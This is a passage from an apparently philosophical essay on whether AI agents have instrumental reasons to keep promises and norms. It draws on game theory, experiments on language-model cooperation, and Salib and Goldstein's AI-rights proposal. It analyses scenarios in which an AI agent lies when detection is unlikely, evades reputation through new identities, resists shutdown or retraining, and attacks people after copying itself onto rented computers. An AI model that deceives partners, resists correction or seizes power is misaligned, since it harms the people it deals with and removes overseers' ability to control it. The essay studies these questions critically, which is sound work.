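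The people who submit the programs can be straightforward maximisers rather than constrained ones, since submitting this program is their best move if the other side does the same. The program then carries out its instructions without deciding whether to follow them. This avoids the step from dispositions to acts without defending it, and it works only if the program that acts is the one the other side read. A supplier that has inspected a promise-keeping agent needs some assurance that the firm won't replace it afterwards.

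Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because an extra space in one of the texts is enough to make both programs cheat. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) addresses this with FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different ways. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the proof that both cooperate exists.

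FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and itself but cheats unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. The original FairBot could search for proofs without limit, but Andrew Critch later showed that similar cooperation is possible between programs with limited computing power.

Programs can cooperate without proofs if they simulate each other. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The 5% ensures that the chain of simulations eventually stops. An opponent that always cheats meets cooperation 5% of the time, so its expected score is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating.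 The method needs only a runnable copy of the opponent, so it is closer to what a firm could do with a trained network, which it can run but not easily read. The firm would still have to stop the copy from recognising that it was in a simulation.

### Which agreements, and with whom

Programs that read each other can sustain unfair agreements as well as fair ones. Tennenholtz proved that, roughly, any outcome can be stable if each side gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. Suppose the first agent's program cheats half the time and the second's always cooperates, but each always cheats if the other agent uses a different program. The first agent then expects 4 points and the second 1.5. The second agent is being exploited, but switching programs would leave it with at most 1.

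Gauthier therefore requires constrained maximisers to cooperate only on terms close enough to fair. His standard of fairness is *minimax relative concession*. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its maximum possible gain that it gives up, and a fair bargain makes the largest such concession as small as possible. Suppose two firms can save $60,000 a year by sharing a warehouse. The larger firm could use the whole saving, but the smaller could gain at most $40,000. Under Gauthier's rule, the larger firm gets $36,000 and the smaller $24,000, so each gives up 40% of its maximum.

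Other bargaining theories divide the saving differently. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. One of its formulas uses John Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains and gives each firm $30,000 in the warehouse case. Each firm does better under either division than with no deal, so mutual benefit alone doesn't determine which division to use. If one constrained maximiser is built to follow Gauthier's theory and the other Nash's, each might regard the other's offer as unfair and reject it, losing the $60,000 saving.

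Levine and colleagues also recognise that working out an ideal bargain takes time and computing power. They suggest that a system should either simulate the negotiation or follow a ready-made rule, depending on which has the greater expected net benefit. The purchasing agent could therefore have an instrumental reason to follow the rule "keep the secrets you promised to keep" without recalculating the rule's advantages for every email. But Levine and colleagues are recommending how to design a system, and they also stipulate that the agreements must be free from deception, manipulation and coercion. An agent that bargains only for its own ends would accept this condition only where deception didn't serve those ends.

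An agreement can also benefit everyone who makes it and harm somebody else. Two suppliers that secretly fix the price of pumps are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the price high is cooperating and undercutting the other is cheating. If both are constrained maximisers, they will keep the price high at their customers' expense. The pricing truces in Andon Labs' simulated vending business were agreements of this kind. A bargain that included the customers would rule out the cartel, but the suppliers have an instrumental reason to include them only if the customers have something to offer or withhold.

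## When breaking a norm pays better than keeping it

The argument from mutual benefit gives an agent a reason to keep a norm only if the agent would lose something by breaking it. Often the agent would lose nothing, because nobody will find out, the parties will never deal with each other again, the agent is strong enough to take what it wants, or the victim has nothing the agent needs. David Hume described most of these cases in the eighteenth century. They take new forms for agents that people can copy, reset and delete.

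### Secrecy

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who accepts honesty as a good general rule but thinks it has exceptions. Unlike Hobbes's Foole, who would break his word to seize a kingdom, the knave commits small, safe frauds. He wants everyone else to keep the rule because he profits from their trust.

Suppose the purchasing agent could falsely report that a shipment of pumps arrived damaged. The claim would bring in $2,000, but if the supplier discovered the lie, it would withdraw trade credit worth $20,000. If p is the chance of discovery, the expected loss is $20,000p, so lying serves the agent's end better than honesty when p is below 0.1.

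Hume offers two replies. The first is that honest people value their integrity and peace of mind more than anything they could gain by fraud. He admits that this won't convince someone who feels no aversion to villainy, and an agent that only wants cheap pumps has no peace of mind to lose. The second is that knaves mean to cheat in moderation but keep giving in to temptation until they ruin their reputations.

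False claims can be profitable even if the agent is eventually caught. If each claim carries a 5% risk of detection, the supplier will probably have caught at least one after 14 claims. But each claim earns $2,000, and the cost of getting caught averages $1,000 per claim, so the agent still makes an average profit of $1,000 on each.

Misjudging the risk is a more serious problem. Suppose the true chance of discovery is always 12%, but the agent estimates 7% half the time and 17% the other half. It lies only when it estimates 7%, which is when it has underestimated the risk. Each lie loses $400 on average, so an agent that never lied would do better. This is a good instrumental argument for following a rule instead of calculating each time, but it weakens as the agent's estimates improve.

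Copying can make an artificial knave more cautious. Suppose the firm runs forty copies that reason alike, so in similar situations either all of them lie or none do. Lying brings in $80,000 in total, but if a supplier catches even one copy, all forty lose their credit, which costs $800,000. Honesty is now more profitable if the chance that at least one copy is caught exceeds 10%. If the discoveries are independent, a risk of about 0.26% per copy is enough to reach that threshold.

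The calculation assumes that suppliers know the copies belong to the same firm. If the firm can give each copy a new name, it may lose only that name when a lie is discovered. If that loss is less than $2,000, the lie pays even if discovery is certain.

Experiments suggest that language models behave differently when there is no record of their past conduct. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), models played games of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent's reward for helping comes from third parties. When agents had no way to share information about past conduct, all the reasoning models consistently refused to help, even when the game had no end. The paper shows that public gossip makes cooperation a possible equilibrium. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 and found average cooperation of 61.9 with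 partners of good reputation and 41.5 with partners of bad reputation. The partner's actual play mattered more, with averages of 91.2 for generous partners and 17.7 for extortionate ones.

Reputation also gives an agent a reason to keep a norm only if the agent cares about what happens to it later. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an AI agent may have several future continuations, or none that it regards as specially its own. If it does not care about its continuations' reputations, repeated dealings give it less reason to cooperate.

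This is a serious problem for an agent that wants credits for itself, but less so for the purchasing agent, whose end is to get cheap pumps for the firm. Losing a discount frustrates that end no matter which copy is running when the supplier finds out.

Memory loss has mixed effects on secrecy. An agent that forgets its lie may contradict itself the next day, which makes discovery more likely. But the agent also can't say what happened if a supplier confronts it.

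### When no further dealings follow

A known last round can undo cooperation in all the earlier ones. People seldom know when their dealings with someone will end, but an artificial agent may have a retirement date in its instructions. A firm may also start a copy of the agent for a single negotiation and delete it the same day.

A short life weakens an agent's instrumental reasons to keep norms only if its goal is equally short-term. If a short-lived copy of an agent has the goal "keep the firm's costs low", next year's prices matter to that goal even though the copy won't be running then. If its goal is "get the lowest price in this negotiation", every negotiation is a last round, because later dealings don't affect whether it succeeds. Firms may well choose the second kind of goal because they can measure success the same day.

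Other features of artificial agents can make it uncertain when their dealings will end. An agent whose developer might restore it from a backup can't be sure that today's dealing is its last. A firm could also create this uncertainty deliberately by leaving the retirement date out of the agent's instructions. Honesty can then still be in the agent's interest, provided that another dealing with the same partner is likely enough.

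A partner also needs memory to retaliate. If the firm erased its agent's memory every night, a supplier could cheat it daily for years. *The Memory Curse* (2026), however, reports that greater recall eroded cooperative intent in language models. The study tested copies of seven open models in four social dilemmas and varied the accessible history from 0 to 80 rounds. After each round, there was a 99% chance of another. The effect may be because a longer record keeps old betrayals in view as well as old favours.

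### Language models when the future shrinks

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models cooperate less when another round becomes less likely. They entered language models and ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the swap of supplier reports. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases, and strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase.

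Each model received a prompt to maximise its total score, which also gave the chance that the match would end after each round. Three of the tournaments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini and differed only in that chance.

| Chance of ending after each round | Weight of the next round (*w*) | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
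| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. The weight of the next round is above the earlier threshold of 0.5 in the first two rows and below it in the third, where Gemini almost stopped cooperating. In that tournament, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase.

The models' written explanations also support this. In a sample of about 3,200, the likely length of the match came up in about 95% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of those from OpenAI's models. In one case, Gemini cooperated despite a 75% chance of the match ending after each round, after miscalculating the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning drives the choice. That is plausible, though a single error can't establish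 it.

Each tournament in the experiment ran only once, with models that were small even then, and GPT-4o mini made only 194 moves in the harshest one. It may have cooperated more there simply because short matches consist mostly of opening moves, made before any partner has cheated.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. Three patterns emerged in the cooperation games:

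- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 56.9% of the time in the last.
- Gemini 3 Pro began at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through the ninth round and fell to zero in the tenth.
- GPT-5 Nano never cooperated more than 2.7% of the time in any round.

People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round of such games. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. A model could also produce a similar figure by mostly copying its partner's last move and ignoring the end of the game. Against fixed strategies, some of which always cheat, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had cheated. The frontier models completed only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

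An agent's identity is also uncertain because a firm can change the model behind it. In Affonso's results, cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A supplier that has learned to trust a firm's agent therefore can't assume that the trust will still be justified after an upgrade.

Cooperation declines more gradually in other experiments. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent chose a quantity, and a higher quantity raised its own profit at the other's expense. An agent that had earlier settled on 3.75 moved to 4.5 in the ninth round and to 5.25, the selfish best response, in the final round.

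Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game where four players each received 20 tokens a round and could put them in a common pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But they didn't cut their contributions when the prompt announced the last round, whereas people's contributions decline as the game goes on. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game without working out what their position in it implies.

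Models can also be insensitive to the level of risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute towards a shared target and risk a loss if they miss it. For four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. An agent like this may keep a norm, but not because it has calculated that breaking it would lead to a loss.

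How to interpret cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared its models with the prediction for a game whose end is known, but the prompts had not mentioned the end. According to a correction, the models' cooperation rates of 89 to 95% could be perfectly rational in a game that might go on.

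A deeper problem is that nobody knows whether the models want the points. Researchers can pay human subjects, but as Perrault and Wilder note, a language model may only be playing along with a scenario. Even if it wants the points, different motives can produce the same choice. Perrault and Wilder discuss OpenAI models that cooperated during training in ways that often reduced an individual copy's chance of success. The copies may have valued the group, or shared a goal that another copy's success would serve. They may also have found it easier to coordinate because they were nearly identical.

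They propose experiments that separate such explanations. In their simulated environment, each model pays 10 credits a round for its computing and faces shutdown if its balance falls below zero. A researcher can vary whether the other model will learn of a generous choice. If generosity disappears when the other model won't find out, the motive was probably instrumental. Perrault and Wilder found that different models cooperated through different mechanisms, but that rewording the task description could also change behaviour dramatically.

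None of these games can show what an agent has reason to do. If GPT-4o mini did have the goal of earning points, its loyalty in the 75% tournament may have been a mistake about how to earn them.

### Superior power

Hume imagines rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. An artificial agent with no ends beyond its task might lack the sympathy that makes the humans in Hume's example gentle.

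Strength can remove an agent's instrumental reason to cooperate. Suppose two agents dispute resources worth 100, each can expect 40 from cooperating, and the attacker loses 10 in a fight whether or not it wins. If its chance of winning is *p*, attacking has an expected value of 100*p* − 10, which is more than 40 when *p* is above 0.5.

Artificial agents can change each of these numbers. An agent that copies itself onto a thousand rented computers may raise *p* over a weekend, before its rivals notice. If it keeps a backup, it may lose little in defeat, and if conflict causes no losses, seizure is the better option whenever *p* is above 0.4. Short life and uncertain identity matter when the resources arrive late. An agent that cares only about its own remaining week has little reason to fight for resources that a successor will use, although an agent with a lasting goal may have plenty.

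One reply is that the strong can't count on staying strong. Suppose *p* is 0.6, so seizure is worth 50, but there is a 25% chance that a still stronger agent will appear and take 60 from any agent with a record of preying on the weak. That lowers the value of seizure to 35, so cooperating is better. But the reply works only if the newcomer learns about that record and acts on it, because restraint today doesn't protect an agent from a newcomer that robs everyone it can.

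Uncertainty about power can even favour aggression. In one version, which political scientists call the *Thucydides Trap*, a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. An agent that expects its rival to overtake it next year has the same reason to attack now.

A second reply is that even very unequal agents can gain from trade. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 20 inspections in an hour, while a person can write one report or make two inspections. The AI is better at both, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to make one inspection. If it gives the person four reports in exchange for two inspections, it ends up with six more reports than if it had made the inspections itself, and the person gets four reports for an hour's work instead of one. Economists say the person has a *comparative advantage* in inspections.

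This shows that trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than robbing them. Suppose the AI could write ten more reports an hour with the land and electricity used for the person's home and food. Taking those resources would gain it more than the six reports it saves by trading. A stronger agent therefore has an instrumental reason to trade with a weaker one only if it gains more from trade than from seizure, or if some institution makes seizure less rewarding.

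### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) say they think law could make peace more advantageous than conflict. They propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, much as corporations can now. Their argument concerns systems that have goals people don't share and that might win a conflict but can't be certain of it. It doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

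They argue that under present law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner has every reason to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are wrong, so the system has reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which "attacking" covers both an AI trying to disempower people and people trying to shut down or retrain the AI. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
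|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better. Threatening the AI with legal punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. In their model, people then exploit the AI's labour, which leaves the AI with 1,500 and people with 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But no such arrangement works if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 3,000.

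Contracts are different because they create value. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforcement, each side would do better to take what the other provides and give nothing back. If a court makes a side that cheats pay damages, both sides prefer to keep the contract, and each gains a payoff of 3. No court could enforce a general promise not to destroy the other side, since the winner might destroy the courts too. But both sides can enforce small contracts, and after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring.

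Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting in this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But if the discounting is steep enough, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange counts for *w* times as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which is more than 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. At 100 exchanges a year, each side must value next year at least about 94% as much as this year. At 10,000 exchanges a year, about 0.25% is enough. The argument is therefore much stronger for frequent or valuable trade than for occasional small deals.

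An AI could also trade peacefully for years and then attack, keeping its earlier gains. If it expected fewer than 1,667 further exchanges, attacking would again give it a higher payoff in this model. People who knew this might attack the AI first.

Under the new payoffs, peace is the best choice only if the other side chooses it too. An AI that trades while people attack still gets 0, whereas fighting back would get it 1,000. The game has become a stag hunt, so each side needs enough confidence that the other will choose peace. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it does better by choosing peace only when people are more than 50% likely, in its estimate, to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, the threshold falls to 10%.

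Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, which they think may be accurate if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate. If the copies can't coordinate, one might start a war that the others would have avoided. Salib and Goldstein also accept that a sufficiently powerful system might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them, although they argue that comparative advantage could keep people useful for longer than many expect.

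The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes AI rights more generally. He called demands for them a huge mistake in a *Guardian* interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, arguing that frontier models already show signs of self-preservation and that rights would eventually prevent people from shutting them down. The article replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's, so an AI's rights need not be absolute.

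Bengio's objection also applies to Salib and Goldstein, though he wasn't answering them. In their model, shutting an AI down counts as an attack, so peace depends on people choosing not to do it. If an AI were trading only until it was strong enough to win, people would have given up their best remedy while they could still use it. A right to shut down dangerous systems would preserve the remedy, but the more freely people could use that right, the less an AI could rely on future trade.

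### Those who can offer nothing

Better enforcement doesn't help people who have no contract to enforce. Suppose the purchasing agent can save $30,000 a year by switching to a supplier that dumps waste in a river, and a village downstream lives by fishing there. The villagers don't buy pumps from the firm, have never heard of it and couldn't harm it if they had, so nothing they could do gives the agent a reason to protect the river.

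Gauthier accepts this consequence. In *Morals by Agreement*, he writes that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit. Many philosophers think a theory with this result can't be a theory of morality. Gauthier's defenders can answer that it covers only part of morality, and that sympathy or some other principle accounts for the rest. But that answer doesn't help with an agent without sympathy or moral ends.

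Excluded parties are sometimes protected because others care about them. If one of the firm's customers cares about the village and would cancel a $200,000 order over the pollution, the agent has a reason to avoid the supplier, but only as long as the customer cares. The treatment of animals suggests that such protection can be fragile. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common although many animals can suffer, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent it.

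Artificial agents can themselves be among the excluded. An agent that loses its memory after every task can't return a favour or punish a betrayal. If it refuses to work, the firm running it can start another copy, so even a useful agent may have nothing to bargain with. Its position is weaker still when its identity is uncertain, because a supplier that owes one copy a favour may not know which of its thousand successors, if any, can claim it. People then have little instrumental reason to keep their promises to such an agent, and the agent has little reason to keep its own when nobody can trace a breach.

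Institutions can give an agent an instrumental reason to protect people who have nothing to offer it. If the law allowed the villagers to sue for $200,000 and they had a 20% chance of winning, using the polluting supplier would cost the firm $40,000 on average, more than the $30,000 it would save. But the villagers had no power to get that law passed, so unless it also served the interests of those who did, somebody must have cared about the village for a reason that wasn't instrumental.

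## Arguments from learning, prudence and agency itself

Some philosophers look for reasons to respect others, including people like the fishing villagers, that don't come from bargaining with them. These arguments start from how an agent learns, its uncertainty about its own future, or what it takes to act at all.

### Learning from other people

Railton begins with infants. A baby can't check whether her eyes and ears are reliable without using them, so if she waited for proof before relying on them, she would never learn anything. She has to trust them and then correct that trust when her expectations fail. She has to treat the people around her the same way, because if she relied on nobody until she had confirmed their reliability, she would miss the experiences from which she could learn whom to trust. Railton calls this attitude default trust.

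Young children also cooperate by default. In their second year, children who can barely walk will try to help a stranger finish a task, without encouragement or a promised reward. Toddlers who have completed a task with a new partner share what they gained. Railton thinks much of human intelligence depends on such cooperation. A two-year-old child and a two-year-old chimpanzee are about equally good at solving problems alone, but the child can also take a role in a joint task and share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do spontaneously. Language depends on this kind of cooperation, and so does knowledge that builds up over generations.

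Railton infers that general intelligence probably develops together with ethical sensitivity, the capacity to notice things like harm and respond appropriately. For example, a child who can tell whether an adult broke a toy on purpose can use this to predict what the adult will do next, decide whether to learn from the adult, and judge whether the adult did wrong.

Railton's informal classroom polls on runaway trolleys also suggest that moral judgment draws on general skills. In one case, students could save five workers by waving them off the track, but another worker would see the wave and step into the trolley's path. Between 70% and 90% said they should wave. In another case, students could beckon a large man onto the track so that his body stopped the trolley, and 60% to 70% said they should not. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton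 suspects that the students were asking what kind of person would do such a thing, a question people also ask when they choose a business partner.

If the two capacities are connected in this way, developers could not easily remove ethical sensitivity from a capable system without damaging its other abilities. Railton points out that psychopaths tend to have poor impulse control and to misjudge bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others. But he concedes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and succeed for years by exploiting others, and replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one. A fleet of self-driving cars, for instance, learns faster if the cars share their data. But one car that took the others' data and contributed none would learn just as much as the rest, like Hume's knave, who profits from other people's honesty.

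This is a theory of how agents learn, and it doesn't yet give the purchasing agent a reason to keep its promise. Trusting others doesn't make the agent trustworthy, since it could believe everything the first supplier tells it about pumps and still leak the price. It could also use ethical sensitivity to deceive, because if it could predict the students' answers, it would know which betrayals to hide. And an agent that needed cooperation to learn may not need it afterwards.

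It is also unclear how much cooperation a machine needs in order to learn. Language models learned to use language mostly by predicting text, without having to cooperate with the people who wrote it.

Railton does make a claim about reasons at the end of the chapter. He suggests that, for learning, people seem more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that superintelligent machines should be able to see this. He admits that this is speculation, but if he is right, such machines would have an instrumental reason to treat people well even when people could not retaliate.

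Suppose an engineer at the first supplier knows why its pumps leak in hot weather, and nobody has written the reason down. If she is on good terms with the purchasing agent, she might mention it, which would save the firm $80,000 in repairs. If she has caught the agent lying, she will send only the data sheet. The agent can't force her to share the information, because it doesn't know there is anything to ask.

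The strength of this reason depends on how much people know that the agent can't learn any other way. Railton also suggests that machines could learn by watching countless hours of human behaviour, and an agent can watch people without treating them as partners. A much stronger agent might also gain more from taking people's land and electricity than from hearing what they know.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) caution that AI agents have not undergone the evolutionary selection that favoured people with social capacities and emotions. In each of fifteen small-scale societies that researchers studied, people would accept a loss to enforce their idea of fairness, and infants are disposed to cooperate before they have learned much about other people. Developers train AI agents from scratch, and although the training data comes from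 people, the agents may be disposed to cooperate only if somebody arranges it. Chai and Railton therefore think that the "upbringing" of AI agents needs as much attention as the upbringing of children.

Chai and Railton still expect AI agents to have an interest in norms of mutual restraint. Almost any agent needs freedom, security and resources to pursue its goals. A superintelligence that dominated everyone would threaten other AI agents as well as people, so those agents would have reason to help prevent it. But Chai and Railton acknowledge that a full answer depends on each agent's reward function. If the dominant agent shared the others' goal, its dominance would not threaten them. For example, if one copy of the purchasing agent cornered the pump market for their firm, it would advance the other copies' goal too.

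### Prudence about an unknown future

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan tries to derive fairness from prudence. A shopper who considers only the likely outcome may steal something when the manager is looking away and the camera seems to be off. But a shopper with a conscience worries that the manager will turn round, that the camera is on after all, or that she will feel guilty next week. She thinks each of these is unlikely but treats them as reason enough not to steal. Arvan thinks conscience consists largely of this habit, which people usually acquire in adolescence after a few risks have turned out badly.

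Such a person would like to know now what she will care about later, so that she can avoid doing anything she will regret. Arvan calls this the "problem of possible future selves", since there are many people she might become and she can't tell which. Arvan's solution is for her to act in a way that all her possible future selves could rationally endorse, knowing that she faced this problem. Some of them may care about other people or about animals, so she has to consider those interests too. Arvan argues that this commits her to four principles:

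- to avoid coercion and minimise it
- to help others
- to negotiate fair compromises when these ideals conflict with each other or with things like friendship
- to develop settled dispositions to do all of this

If the argument works, it applies to the fishing village, because an agent that might one day care about the villagers would have to take account of them now, even though they have nothing to offer it.

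Arvan cites experiments to support the psychological part of this argument. People prompted to think about their futures saved more money and became less inclined to lie, cheat or sell stolen goods. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to interfere with this kind of thinking, people became less prudent and behaved less morally. But thinking ahead may improve people's conduct because they can usually expect punishment or guilt if they behave badly. An agent that expected neither might use its foresight to confirm that it could behave badly without consequences.

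The purchasing agent also has no obvious reason to treat an unlikely outcome as the worried shopper does. If the first supplier is very unlikely to discover a leak, leaking is clearly the better bet, even though the agent can't rule out discovery. The agent would need a strong aversion to possible regret to hold back, and that doesn't follow from wanting cheap pumps.

An agent with a permanent goal would not be uncertain about its future interests, but real agents might be, because their owners can reassign them. The purchasing agent might regret having leaked the price if the firm put it in charge of supplier relations next year, but it might regret having kept quiet if the firm told it to cut costs even harder. It isn't obvious why a future self that cared only about costs would endorse a fair compromise with the agent's other possible future selves.

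Arvan accepts that a machine would face this problem only if it had the right motives, and proposes that developers program them in. Arvan expects AI systems to solve the problem more reliably than people, since they can simulate more outcomes, as chess programs already do. Programming in these motives may be a good way to design an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent without them has any reason to be fair.

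### Practices in place of goals

The arguments so far assume that an agent has goals and looks for ways to achieve them. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* rejects this picture and argues that people act rationally by taking part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, whose actions and standards sustain each other. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes the best mathematics as part of a larger story that leads to more good mathematics. A mathematician who cares about the subject promotes it by doing it well, which the essay generalizes as "promote *x* *x*-ingly".

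Promoting a practice by means other than its own tends to damage it. If scientists spread their theories by bribery and threats, the theories that spread would be those with the richest or most frightening supporters. A government might set up a secret police force to protect democracy and raise the force's budget whenever it reported an agitator. The force would soon have a motive to find more agitators, and might distort the policy it was supposed to serve. So even a government that treats democracy as a quantity to maximise has an instrumental reason to promote it democratically.

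The essay treats kindness and honesty as practices that people can carry into everything else they do. It proposes that an agent devoted to such a quality should score each action by adding two amounts. For honesty, the formula would be

U(a) = f(h(a)) + g(H(a)),

where h(a) is how honest the action itself is and H(a) is how much honesty it can be expected to lead to later. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower.

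Suppose f, which scores an action's own honesty, runs from 0 to 10, and g, which scores its effect on future honesty, runs from 0 to 4. A completely honest action that does little for future honesty might score 10 + 1 = 11. A slightly less candid one that does a great deal for future honesty might score 8 + 4 = 12, so the agent would choose it. But an outright lie scores 0 on f and therefore at most 4 in total, so the agent, which maximises its score, won't tell that lie to promote honesty later.

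This only helps if the agent already cares about honesty. An agent that cares about cheap pumps could follow the formula by promoting cheap pumps cheaply, which might include lying. The standards of fair dealing that belong to buying as a practice might rule this out, but some practices, such as poker, have standards that allow deception. The Gradient also grants that some forms of "anti-excellence" are good at spreading themselves.

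The essay asks whether an AI devoted to mathematics would harvest the Earth for computing power. It suggests that mathematics may have natural boundaries that exclude this, but finds them hard to draw because a mathematician also has to buy pens and take the bus to work. It also imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that serves its clients well but strips the Earth of resources to do so. The essay proposes giving such agents the practices of kindness, honesty and respect as well, so that the moral constraints come from those practices rather than from mathematics or therapy.

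### From acting to claiming rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must respect the rights of all other agents or contradict themselves. Each step of his argument describes what an agent has to accept from its own point of view:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
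3. I can't pursue this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, because otherwise I would be accepting that others may take them away.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.
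8. So I must respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

An argument like this would be very useful for powerful artificial agents, because it doesn't depend on their being vulnerable or caring about anyone. Under it, the purchasing agent would have to respect the villagers' rights because the villagers have purposes.

Critics object in particular to the move from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. Jan Narveson argued that agents don't need rights in order to act, only enough non-interference. A goalkeeper needs the striker to miss, but she doesn't think he has a duty to. The purchasing agent likewise needs suppliers not to block its messages, but it can try to prevent blocking without thinking that a supplier who blocks them does anything wrong.

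The other disputed move is from "I must claim a right" to "others have that right". Suppose the agent says that others ought to leave it alone, and its only ground is that it needs them to. To be consistent, it must admit that the villagers could say the same based on their own needs. But it doesn't follow that their needs give the agent a reason to do anything. Two people bidding for a painting can each admit that the other has just as good a reason to want it, without having to stop bidding.

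Gewirth's defenders can answer that a claim to a right is more than a wish. If the agent claims a right against the villagers, it must think that its needs give them a reason to leave it alone. It would then be arbitrary to deny that the villagers' needs give it a reason too. This seems correct, but it makes the earlier move harder to defend. An agent that only wants cheap pumps may have to want others not to interfere, but it isn't clear why it must think that its wanting this gives them a reason. An agent can probably avoid making any claim strong enough to yield rights for everyone. Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth's argument in a 1991 book, but other philosophers remain unconvinced.

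A designer could also build an agent that rejects the argument at an even earlier step. Suppose the firm tells an agent to buy pumps unless someone there tells it to stop. The agent needs a working server to buy pumps, but it doesn't regard an order to stop as a threat to anything it values. It can therefore act for a purpose without demanding that the firm leave it alone. It is much harder to imagine a person with this attitude to everything they do.

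But if Gewirth was right, his argument would benefit the purchasing agent as well as bind it. As long as it was an agent in his sense, the firm would have to respect its freedom and could not rewrite its goal at will.

### What action requires

Gewirth tries to derive morality from what agents must claim, whereas *constitutivists* try to derive norms from what makes something an agent, or its behaviour an action. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, explains the appeal of this approach with the example of a house. A house should provide shelter because that is what houses are for, and anyone who asks for a further reason hasn't understood what a house is. If action also has a built-in standard, it may make no sense to ask why an agent should meet it.

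Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, which means making oneself a unified agent instead of a heap of impulses. As in her account of reasons, this requires acting on principles that could hold as universal laws. Suppose the purchasing agent's principle is to leak secret prices whenever it would profit. If every buyer did this, suppliers would stop sharing secret prices with buyers, and there would be nothing to leak. So on Korsgaard's view, an agent that leaked would fail at something every agent must do in order to act.

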